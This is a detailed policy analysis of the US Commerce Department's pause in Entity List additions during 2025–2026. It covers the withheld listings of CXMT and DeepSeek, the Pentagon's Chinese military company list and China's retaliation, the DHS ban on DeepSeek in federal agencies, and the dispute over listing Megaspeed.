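BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, when it added 140 companies, most of them connected with chipmaking equipment, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Four senators, two from each party, called the omission "increasingly untenable" and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to list CXMT and apply the foreign direct product rule to it.

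Three days after their letter, the Financial Times, citing five people, reported that Commerce had compiled a list of Chinese companies to blacklist, including CXMT (summarised in Klimasinska, 2025, *Trump Admin Split on Adding Chinese Chipmakers to Blacklist*). Some officials argued that acting then could hurt the trade talks with China. A source also told Reuters that Commerce was considering CXMT for the Entity List (Ward, 2025, *US considers more Chinese companies for 'entity list,' source says*).

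This helps support the motive that Reuters reported in June 2026, because it comes from another news organization, a year earlier, and concerns a company on the same unpublished list. But it shows only that officials were arguing, and BIS kept adding companies to the Entity List until October 2025. If the committee approved CXMT after that argument, as seems likely, the officials who wanted it listed won the vote, but the listing wasn't published.

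The Pentagon designated CXMT a Chinese military company in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing CXMT from the list but withdrew the notice the same day, and in June it kept CXMT on the list. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes the withdrawal as unexplained. CXMT sued in August, saying that it makes chips for civilian use and "is not affiliated with the Chinese military". The designation mainly affects defence contracts, but according to The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list*, many see it as a step towards the Entity List.

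Members of Congress kept pressing Commerce. In July 2026 John Moolenaar and the Democratic congressman George Whitesides asked Lutnick to speed up a formal review of whether to list CXMT, in a letter summarised in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). The request was odd because Reuters had reported a month earlier that the committee that decides on listings had already approved CXMT's. If Reuters was right, the listing only had to be published, and another review would have delayed it.

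Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 12 November that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". He urged him to keep the company out of the American market and deny it American technology. An Entity List entry would deny it the technology but would not keep it out of the market. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that lawmakers from both parties were by then attacking Lutnick over chip exports. A White House official replied that Trump had "complete confidence" in him.

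### CXMT's growth while it waited

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by 박 (2026) in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 and Micron 21.

CXMT's revenue for the quarter was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times what it was a year earlier. Most of that came from the AI boom, which had made memory scarce. The whole market's revenue grew 369 percent, although shipments rose only about 4 percent, so a memory maker that just kept its share would have done very well. CXMT's gross margin reached 89.5 percent. The company had lost money in the first nine months of 2025 and expected a profit of at least 131 billion yuan for the same months of 2026, according to *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026).

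CXMT went public in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and its shares opened 471 percent above the issue price. Seventeen days later it passed Tencent to become China's most valuable listed company, The Next Web reported.

Delay has therefore made a listing riskier. In 2025 BIS would have been blacklisting a loss-making company with a twentieth of the market. That company is now the most valuable on China's stock markets and has long-term supply contracts with several large customers, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Any Commerce official who worried about Beijing's reaction in 2025 has more reason to worry now.

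Listing CXMT may also achieve less if the company installs more Chinese machines, which don't depend on American parts and engineers. CXMT is spending 34.9 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) on an expansion that DIGITIMES (2026) links to China's push for domestic chipmaking equipment.

### Who would gain and lose from listing CXMT

A listing would hurt CXMT more than DeepSeek, because a memory factory's machines need a constant supply of spare parts and regular servicing by their makers. CXMT faced a milder disruption of this kind in February 2025, when American equipment suppliers began withdrawing their staff from its factories after new export rules. TrendForce's *CXMT's Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) predicted problems with its output and technology into 2026. CXMT's chief executive nevertheless reported better yields and higher factory utilization in November 2026,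 so the company evidently coped. A listing on the usual terms would be harder to cope with, since it would cover everything subject to the EAR, including tools for making older kinds of chip.

The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would lose sales. China supplied 26.4 percent of Applied's revenue in the quarter ending in April 2026 and 26 percent of Lam's in the quarter ending in June, according to Weiss Ratings' *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits*. Those percentages cover all Chinese customers, so the loss from CXMT alone would be smaller.

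Some of that business would probably go to foreign competitors. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers outside the United States earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened controls on American ones. This is why the senators also wanted the foreign direct product rule. In its strictest form, the rule can cover a foreign-made machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment. But it exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls, so CXMT's access to Japanese and Dutch machines would depend partly on those countries' governments.

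Chinese toolmakers would gain orders. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix would gain from a weaker competitor, though in a shortage they can already sell nearly everything they make.

Memory buyers would lose if CXMT's output fell, because DRAM prices have roughly quadrupled since autumn 2025. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reports that Apple, Dell and HP were all evaluating CXMT's chips by August 2026. They might not save much money, since a group of senators told Apple in a letter that CXMT sometimes charges more than its competitors (quoted in Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*). But an extra supplier is valuable in a shortage even at the same price.

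Apple has lobbied for a guarantee that BIS will not list CXMT. The Next Web's *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (2026) explains that a listing would restrict American buyers. The Entity List doesn't prohibit purchases, but a listing could hurt Apple less directly. CXMT might struggle to keep its factories running, and Apple might need a licence to send it unpublished specifications for a customised chip.

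Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wants Washington to refuse the guarantee and list CXMT. He acknowledges that his employer would benefit from cheaper memory. He argues that approval by Apple would help a state-backed company become a global competitor even if every chip stayed in phones sold in China. But his argument is mostly about American purchases, and Moolenaar and Whitesides asked for a separate ban on those, covering CXMT's memory in AI systems, data centres and critical infrastructure.

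The shortage gives the administration a domestic reason not to list CXMT, which it doesn't have for DeepSeek. But Lutnick's public position doesn't fit that explanation well. In August he said he had told Apple "plainly" that American technology companies shouldn't use Chinese memory, according to *Lutnick Draws Red Line* (2026). He was discouraging CXMT's most prestigious potential customer while his own department withheld the listing. Perhaps he was willing to oppose CXMT in an interview but not through a formal measure that Beijing could answer with one of its own.

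### The rest of the backlog

Reuters described several other groups of Chinese companies, some of which were much closer to a listing than others.

| Companies | Number | How far they had got | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and CXMT | 2 | The committee had approved them | Two people |
| Makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and AI developers | At least 75 | They had been through the committee and were due for listing | One of the two |
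| Suppliers for Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025 | "Multiple" | They were due for listing, but Reuters does not mention a vote on them | One of the two |
| Sellers of restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities | Dozens | Officials had identified them as security risks | A third person |
| Makers of drones and robot dogs for China's military | Not given | Officials had picked them as potential targets | The third person |

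Adding these numbers together could count some companies twice. The 75 may include DeepSeek and CXMT, and the total of more than 100 approved companies may include the drone suppliers. The last two groups may be entirely outside that total.

If the total is only a little over 100, about three quarters of the backlog is chip and AI companies, and China resents American controls most in those industries. The US would be listing the drone suppliers over Russia's war rather than competition with China, but Beijing would still see Chinese companies on an American blacklist.

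They also help explain why, in the Reuters account, BIS stopped listing companies from every country if it was worried only about China. Goods for Russia or Iran often travel through intermediaries elsewhere, some of them Chinese. An official who wanted no new Chinese entries would have had to remove those companies from a Russian or Iranian round of listings, or delay the whole round. That doesn't fully explain the gap, since BIS could have published the remaining names.

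### Why an obscure company can matter more

Suppose a distributor in Ohio receives an order for ordinary electronic components from an unfamiliar trading company in Shenzhen. Many such parts need no licence for China. The distributor checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, finds nothing and ships the order. If BIS knows that the buyer supplies a drone factory but hasn't published the buyer's name, the distributor can't learn this from the list.

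An order from DeepSeek would be different because the distributor would recognise the name and would need a licence to send it an advanced AI chip anyway.

BIS depends heavily on exporters' own checks. CSIS notes that BIS has "only a few hundred employees" to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, and that Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, have used networks of shell companies to deceive American suppliers. Enforcement also relies on the list. Koren and Spicher report that six of the seven American export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June arose from Entity List violations. Prosecutors can still pursue an unlisted intermediary for breaking other export rules, but they can't bring the simplest charge, an Entity List violation.

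Intermediaries are easy to replace, which weakens the effect of listing them. A trading company can change its name in weeks, as Tenco did repeatedly, so BIS has to keep listing traders. Listing CXMT once would have a lasting effect because it cannot move or hide its factories.

### How many rounds BIS missed

Between 2018 and 2024 BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average, by Koren and Spicher's count. Its last additions before the pause took effect on 8 October 2025, and by 26 June 2026 there had been no more:

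- From 8 October 2025 to 26 June 2026 is 261 days.
- 261 ÷ 35 ≈ 7.5, so BIS had missed about seven rounds.
- By 12 November 2026, when Cotton wrote his letter, the gap was 400 days.
- 400 ÷ 35 ≈ 11.4, so BIS had missed about eleven rounds.

This is a rough measure. BIS never kept to a timetable, and the average includes the years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when BIS had unusually many companies to add. Rounds also vary greatly in size. One might contain a handful of names, but the December 2024 round contained 140.

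The senators wrote in May 2025 that the US had listed more than 760 Chinese firms since 2020, or about 12 a month if they were counting from January 2020. At that pace, the US would have added about 100 more in the eight and a half months to late June 2026, which is close to the size of the reported backlog. The match is partly luck, because Reuters dates the approval of DeepSeek, CXMT and others to 2025, so the names did not simply build up month by month. But it does suggest that the backlog consists of ordinary listings that were not published, and that publishing them would not have been an exceptional crackdown.

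Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, compared the list to whack-a-mole and told Reuters that "you've got to keep whacking the moles". He thinks the lack of new entries is probably letting American technology reach adversaries. That inference is reasonable given how procurement networks behave, although he didn't cite a shipment that a listing would have stopped.

Kevin Kurland, the former Commerce official, said the lack of listings "demonstrates that trade policy is overshadowing" a national security tool. He may be right, but the lack of listings alone can't prove it, because a bureau that was unable to do its work would also have failed to list the companies.

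### Whether BIS was able to act

The capacity explanation has some support. BIS was already small in December 2024, the date of the CSIS staff figure, before the second Trump administration took office. BIS had never replaced the Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access, so the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which welcomed the rule as Commerce's work, is poor evidence of the bureau's strength.

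But the bureau had been just as small when it was adding names every 35 days. And if Reuters' sources are right, officials had already done the slow work of gathering evidence and winning a vote on the approved companies, and only had to draft and publish the entries. A shortage of staff might explain a delay of months in publishing 100 names and their aliases, but the bureau published none for more than a year, when it could have published five, or only the drone suppliers.

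BIS also had other work, including licensing hundreds of thousands of chips for China. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters that stopped shipments of chipmaking tools to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong and to Huali, according to investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026). So Commerce could still identify a Chinese company as a risk and cut it off from American suppliers during the pause.

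Those letters also count against the diplomatic explanation, because Commerce sent them only weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Officials who feared any step that might annoy China would have been unlikely to restrict a Chinese chipmaker then. The two explanations fit together better if officials specifically feared public blacklisting. Such letters are private, and Commerce can withdraw them without publishing a rule. News of them got out, but Beijing did not have to respond to an official notice naming Chinese companies as threats.

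Shepardson also notes that, the day before Cotton's letter, Axios reported that Lutnick had stalled Trump's crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If that is accurate, the obstacle was the secretary's own decision rather than simply a shortage of staff. It would also mean that Commerce was holding back measures the president wanted, at least against those companies, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts that blame the White House for the delay.

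Lack of capacity may still have lengthened the delay. An overworked bureau has little reason to spend time on 100 entries that its leaders don't want to publish, and the longer the entries wait, the more checking they need, because companies move or change their names. That could explain a slow recovery once the leadership changed its mind. It doesn't explain the delay in listing DeepSeek, whose name and address are well known and whose entry would take a few lines.

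## The Pentagon list and the federal ban on DeepSeek

While BIS added no one to the Entity List, two other departments acted publicly against Chinese technology companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon designated Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of others as Chinese military companies, and China retaliated two weeks later. In October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that it had banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies. Neither measure restricts what Americans may sell to China. But the administration was evidently willing to annoy Beijing publicly, so a general wish to avoid tension cannot alone explain why DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List.

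### The June 2026 update of the Section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the secretary of defense to name the Chinese military companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. The Pentagon announced its latest list on 8 June 2026, and the Federal Register carried the notice on 10 June. The list has 188 entries, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). The law firm Cleary picked out these additions in Cleary Trade Watch (2026):

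- Alibaba and Baidu, both of which develop large AI models
- the electric-car makers BYD and NIO
- Unitree, which makes robot dogs and humanoid robots
- TP-Link, which makes internet routers
- WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies

The Pentagon also removed ten companies without giving reasons.

DeepSeek is almost certainly not on the list. Cleary's lawyers do not mention it, and they would hardly have left China's best-known AI company out of the notable additions. The omission is surprising because the definition is so broad. Even without military customers, a company can qualify by receiving state support through research programmes linked to military planning, or by having its premises in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone". If DeepSeek had willingly helped China's armed forces, as the State Department official told Reuters in 2025, the Pentagon should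 have found it easier to designate than a car maker.

Nobody has reported why DeepSeek is not on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon may have doubted the evidence, or doubted that offering an app and downloadable models amounts to operating in the United States. Somebody may also have held DeepSeek back from this list, as reportedly happened with the Entity List.

#### The version withdrawn in February

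On 13 February the Pentagon had announced a nearly identical list, which it withdrew within an hour. The only notable difference DLA Piper found was that the June list kept the memory-chip makers CXMT and Yangtze Memory Technologies. So the Pentagon had settled on most of its new names by February, then waited almost four months to publish them.

The final list came out a little over three weeks after Trump left China, so the administration may have waited until his trip to Beijing was over. The timing is also consistent with a disagreement inside the government about the two chipmakers.

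The law requires the Pentagon to publish its list at least once a year. The previous list was dated 7 January 2025, so the June list was five months late. BIS has no such deadline for the Entity List, which may partly explain why the two departments acted differently, although the deadline did not require the Pentagon to add Alibaba.

#### What the Pentagon may no longer buy

For most of its history, the list carried few direct penalties. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred, with some exceptions, from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or companies they control. Cleary expects little immediate effect because few listed companies sell directly to the Pentagon.

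A wider ban begins on 30 June 2027 and covers goods and services that the Pentagon buys indirectly. The first ban stops an air base from buying routers from a listed manufacturer, and the wider one will also stop it from buying a communications system containing those routers from an American contractor. Contractors will therefore have to check their own suppliers, and some will probably drop listed ones altogether. Neither ban applies to purchases by other federal departments.

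A listing can have further consequences under other laws. Every two years the president must report to Congress on whether any listed company also belongs on a certain Treasury list. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on that list, so being added to it would affect Alibaba and Baidu, which have American investors. Another law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire lobbyists working for Chinese military companies, according to Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors*. None of this stops a listed company from buying American goods.

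### China's answer of 22 June

China's commerce ministry responded two weeks later by putting ten American companies on its own export control list. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names them:

| Business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Drones, radar and marine robots | Red Cat Holdings, Teal Drones, IMSAR, Jaia Robotics |
| Other defence and aerospace | Aveox, Ball Aerospace & Technologies, Oshkosh Defense, L3Harris Maritime Services |
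| Rare earths | MP Materials, USA Rare Earth |

Chinese exporters may no longer send these companies dual-use goods and had to stop deliveries already under way. The ban also forbids people in other countries from passing dual-use goods from China on to them. Exporters can still supply a company with a special and genuine need if the ministry approves, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ministry said it was responding to the Pentagon's list.

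This is the best available evidence of how China might retaliate against a large round of Entity List additions, because it shows how China reacted during the truce to an American list that included many well-known companies. The Pentagon had added 65 companies, by the law firm WilmerHale's count, so China cut off about one American company for every six or seven Chinese companies added. At that rate, publishing the 100-odd names that the End-User Review Committee had reportedly approved would lead China to cut off about 15 American companies.

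That would hurt those companies, but the country could bear it. China did not bring back the worldwide rare-earth controls it had suspended in 2025, Xi still visited Washington in September, and both governments later extended the truce. But China's choice of targets was more pointed than one would guess from their number. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are trying to build an American supply of the metals that give China its leverage, and losing Chinese equipment or materials could slow them.

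The estimate may be too low. The Pentagon's list mostly damages reputations, while the Entity List cuts companies off from chips, machine parts and software, so Beijing might retaliate more severely. Listing CXMT, which is important to Chinese chipmaking, could also anger Beijing more than the designation of a car maker did. And China had known since February roughly whom the Pentagon would name, so it had months to plan a measured response.

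Officials who already feared retaliation could say that the episode proved them right, since China had punished American companies over a list that barely restricted anyone. Their opponents could reply that the truce had survived. The retaliation came six days after Reuters's 16 June report, so it cannot have caused the delay described there.

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the ban as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. DHS made it public on 19 October 2026, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day. The most detailed account of the text is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026).

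#### Legal basis

Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who judge whether a supplier or product puts the government at risk. Anyone can refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and secret information and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The first order under the law was not issued until 2025.

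#### Scope and deadlines

The order requires civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, take DeepSeek off their lists of approved products, and remove any products from these companies that they already have. It does not cover national security systems or the secure systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

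An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must ask for an exception within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as that removing the product would harm a critical part of its work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of DHS, decides on these requests. The order encourages agencies to watch their network traffic and tighten their controls against data theft until the products are gone.

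Accounts disagree about when the 60-day period for requesting exceptions began. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but Bot Mutiny says the order gives its release date as 24 July. July is more likely, since a Reuters story on KSL, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, also refers to a July memo. Sixty days from 24 July is 22 September, so the period had apparently ended four weeks before the public learned of the order.

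#### Stated reasons

DHS was mainly worried about data, for much the same reasons as the House committee in 2025. DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, where the authorities can access it. DHS added that what officials type into the app could give the Chinese government useful information about Americans or federal programmes. The order also cites outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warns that the models "may contain malware".

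The order describes what use of DeepSeek "may" lead to, which leaves open whether any of this has happened. The State Department official, by contrast, said in 2025 that the company was already sharing user information with Beijing. The order calls DeepSeek privately owned, and the reasons for the order reported by Bot Mutiny do not include military work or smuggled chips, so it gives the public little new evidence on the claims that would best justify adding DeepSeek to the Entity List.

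Johnson observes that some of these concerns would apply to other AI models, including American ones, because every chatbot receives whatever its users type. DeepSeek differs in where its servers are located and in its exposure to Chinese law.

#### Copies that run on American servers

The data argument is weaker for open-weight copies of DeepSeek's models. Suppose an American software company downloads one, runs it in a data centre in Virginia and uses it in a document-summarising tool that it sells to the Department of Agriculture. The department's files never go to China, and DeepSeek doesn't know the tool exists.

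The department must remove it anyway, because the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". None of the published accounts mentions an exemption for copies hosted in the United States. DHS's remaining argument against such a copy is that the model itself might be unsafe. It might be, but the cited research on the iPhone app is not evidence of that, because the app and the model are separate software.

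Agencies may also struggle to find these copies. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in American business, for which they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used, but that much of this use was hard to track. A developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from, so an agency would often have to rely on what its supplier says.

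### How Beijing and DeepSeek responded

DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment from the Associated Press, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

The Chinese government responded on 20 October. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, repeated the usual objection to overstretching the concept of national security and promised to "resolutely safeguard" the rights of Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026)). The commerce ministry responded more angrily, accusing Washington of disregarding what the two presidents had agreed and promising "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

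The condition about substantive harm let Beijing complain without having to act, and Beijing seems not to have acted. Three weeks later it extended the suspension of its measures against American companies. Chinese experts also played down the ban, saying that such restrictions could raise AI costs and hurt innovation but would not stop Chinese models from spreading around the world (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

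The ban named DeepSeek publicly, so Beijing's mild reaction in October gave some reassurance to any American officials who feared that naming China's most famous AI company would in itself bring retaliation. But an Entity List entry would do DeepSeek more harm and might well meet the ministry's condition.

The timing suggests that officials were still careful about publicity. DHS kept the order out of the Federal Register for almost three months, a period that included Xi's state visit in late September. No source says the visit was the reason, and DHS may have wanted agencies to remove the software before it disclosed that they had been using it. But delaying the announcement until after a summit would be consistent with Commerce's use of private letters against Hua Hong in April.

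If the government had a policy of sparing DeepSeek embarrassment before the summit, three agencies did not follow it. Bot Mutiny reports that on 8 September, two weeks before Xi arrived, the National Security Agency, the FBI and DHS's cybersecurity agency publicly accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

### Earlier bans and the No Adversarial AI Act

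By October 2026 much of the American government had already restricted DeepSeek. The Navy warned its personnel against it in January 2025, though it later said it was applying a general rule about public AI tools that also covered ChatGPT. The Commerce Department, which has not published DeepSeek's Entity List entry, banned the app from its own devices. NASA also restricted DeepSeek, as did the governments of Australia and Taiwan, among others, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute.

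Texas, New York and Virginia were among the first states to restrict the use of DeepSeek, in early 2025. One state's order covers employees' devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A December 2025 federal law applies to the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

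The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so it would not stop an agency from replacing a DeepSeek model with one from Alibaba. The Pentagon's contracting bans would not stop other agencies from doing this either, because they apply only to the Pentagon. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would close this gap by restricting federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It has exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

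Under the bill, the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to draw up a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries, and the White House budget office would have to publish it within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The council would update the list at least every 180 days, according to CongressDocket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*. When DHS announced its ban, John Moolenaar, the bill's sponsor, said the bill would build on that ban if passed.

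### Why a ban on government use cannot replace an export restriction

The three instruments have different purposes, and only one of them limits what a Chinese company can buy.

| | Entity List | Section 1260H list | DHS order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The End-User Review Committee votes, and BIS publishes | The secretary of defense | The secretary of homeland security, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council |
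| What it forbids | Sending the company US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Pentagon contracts with the company and, from 30 June 2027, Pentagon purchases that include its products | Buying the company's products, or keeping them on government systems |
| Who must obey | Anyone, in any country, who handles the controlled items | The Pentagon and, in practice, its contractors | Federal civilian agencies and, in practice, their suppliers |
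| What it costs the company | American chips, parts, software and technical help | Pentagon business, reputation and possibly American investors | Federal customers and reputation |

A ban on government use protects the government by keeping officials from, for example, pasting confidential memos into DeepSeek's app. The ban is worth having even if the case for adding DeepSeek to the Entity List is weak, because its justification doesn't depend on DeepSeek having done anything wrong.

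The most serious allegations are that DeepSeek bought banned Nvidia chips through shell companies and that its engineers work for the Chinese army. Removing its app from federal computers would not stop either activity. On the day DHS announced the ban, an exporter could still apply for a licence to sell DeepSeek H200 chips.

The ban probably costs DeepSeek very little money. Anyone can use its open-weight models without paying it, and federal agencies were never important customers. FedScoop reported that White House staff informally asked agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek soon after it became famous. They apparently found little use. The damage to its reputation may matter more if banks or hospitals follow the government's example.

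The ban also doesn't restrict anyone else's use of the models. The House committees describe attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither the DHS order nor an Entity List entry would have stopped the attacker from getting that model.

An export restriction could at least make DeepSeek's next models slower or more expensive to build, but the House committees' own evidence casts doubt on how much. In September 2026, after Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 20 months, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs by itself. The committees also say that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, judged the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations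 released so far.

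## The Megaspeed listings of November 2026

BIS ended its pause on 23 November 2026 by filing a rule that added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others to the Entity List, 411 days after the previous additions took effect. The seven do not include DeepSeek or CXMT, and none of them is in China. In the two weeks before the filing, the treasury secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Department for blocking the Megaspeed listing, and Trump publicly explained why Commerce had been cautious. Until then, nearly everything known about why listings were being withheld had come from anonymous officials.

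### The investigation

Megaspeed is a data-centre company that bought Nvidia's AI chips. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), it began as a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, and American investigators have spent more than a year examining who owns Megaspeed and whether it smuggled chips into China. The company denies wrongdoing. As of 24 November, Bot Mutiny knew of no criminal charges against it.

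The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement dated 16 November, which they released the next day. They gave this timeline:

- In 2024 Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, and opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
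- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments did not reveal what the inspectors found or explain why BIS left Megaspeed off the Entity List for another 17 months, although a significant risk of diversion would have been enough to list it. BIS was still adding companies until October 2025, so the pause cannot explain the first few months of that delay. Prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion because American agents had questioned its chief executive.

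The New York Times has published a less flattering version, in which Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. Raw Story's *GOP lawmakers zero in on Lutnick as classified memo raises explosive questions* (2026) summarises the newspaper's reporting slightly differently. In its summary, the case moved suddenly to the Justice Department soon after Nvidia's top lawyer started asking about it. The lawyer said that a senior official under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Nvidia it could ask.

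Everyone therefore agrees that the Justice Department took over, but they disagree about whether Commerce was passing a serious case to prosecutors or getting rid of it. If Commerce was doing Nvidia a favour, the Megaspeed delay had a commercial motive that had little to do with Beijing. But according to the official account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so it had few direct sales left to protect. It may still have wanted to avoid an official finding that its chips had been reaching China.

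### Why the listing became urgent

On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. Megaspeed said that she had left the company in August 2025. The scandal drew national attention to Megaspeed, and lawmakers demanded to know why it was not on the Entity List.

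Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back on 23 November, after Trump assured the directors that Huang's return posed no threat to national security. Commerce released the Megaspeed listing hours later, Pereira reported in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*. DeepSeek has never caused the administration a comparable embarrassment, so Commerce has been under much less pressure to list it.

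### Who blocked the listing

#### Bessent's charge

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen". He added that reporters would have to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Commerce did not immediately respond, according to Lotz (2026) in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*.

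Bessent's remark fits the rules of the End-User Review Committee. The trade representative has no seat on the committee, but if the Treasury took part, the three departments Bessent named could have outvoted Commerce and Energy.

Bessent did not mention a vote. Perhaps the committee had approved listing Megaspeed and Commerce was not publishing the decision, as Reuters' sources said happened with DeepSeek. Or perhaps the other departments never forced a vote because they expected Commerce to ignore the result. In either case, the other departments needed Commerce to draft and publish the entry, and Commerce did not do so.

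Bessent led the trade talks with China, so he is unlikely to be careless about relations with Beijing. If he thought the truce could survive listing Megaspeed, that is a serious argument against Lutnick's fears. That argument is weaker for DeepSeek, since Beijing would probably care more about a famous company in Hangzhou than about a data-centre operator in Singapore.

#### The Axios account

Two days before the interview, Axios had published two stories about what happened in private. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) relied on six high-level sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them.

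According to these sources, Lutnick met Bessent and other senior officials in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. Bessent asked why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. The other officials present, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, sided with Bessent.

The group then went to the Oval Office, where Trump called Elon Musk for advice. Lutnick warned that restricting the companies suspected of diverting chips would "start a trade war with China". Musk and everyone else favoured going ahead, and Trump told them to get it done. After they left the room, Lutnick proposed to develop some options and come back, but six days later nothing had happened.

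Axios reported that Trump had approved similar action twice before, in May and August, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted both times. In May, the president and other officials, including Lutnick, had received a highly classified memo about Alice Huang. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had spent the past year "undoing" other officials' efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable because he worried about escalating the trade war. They also said that officials had repeatedly warned Kessler about the company.

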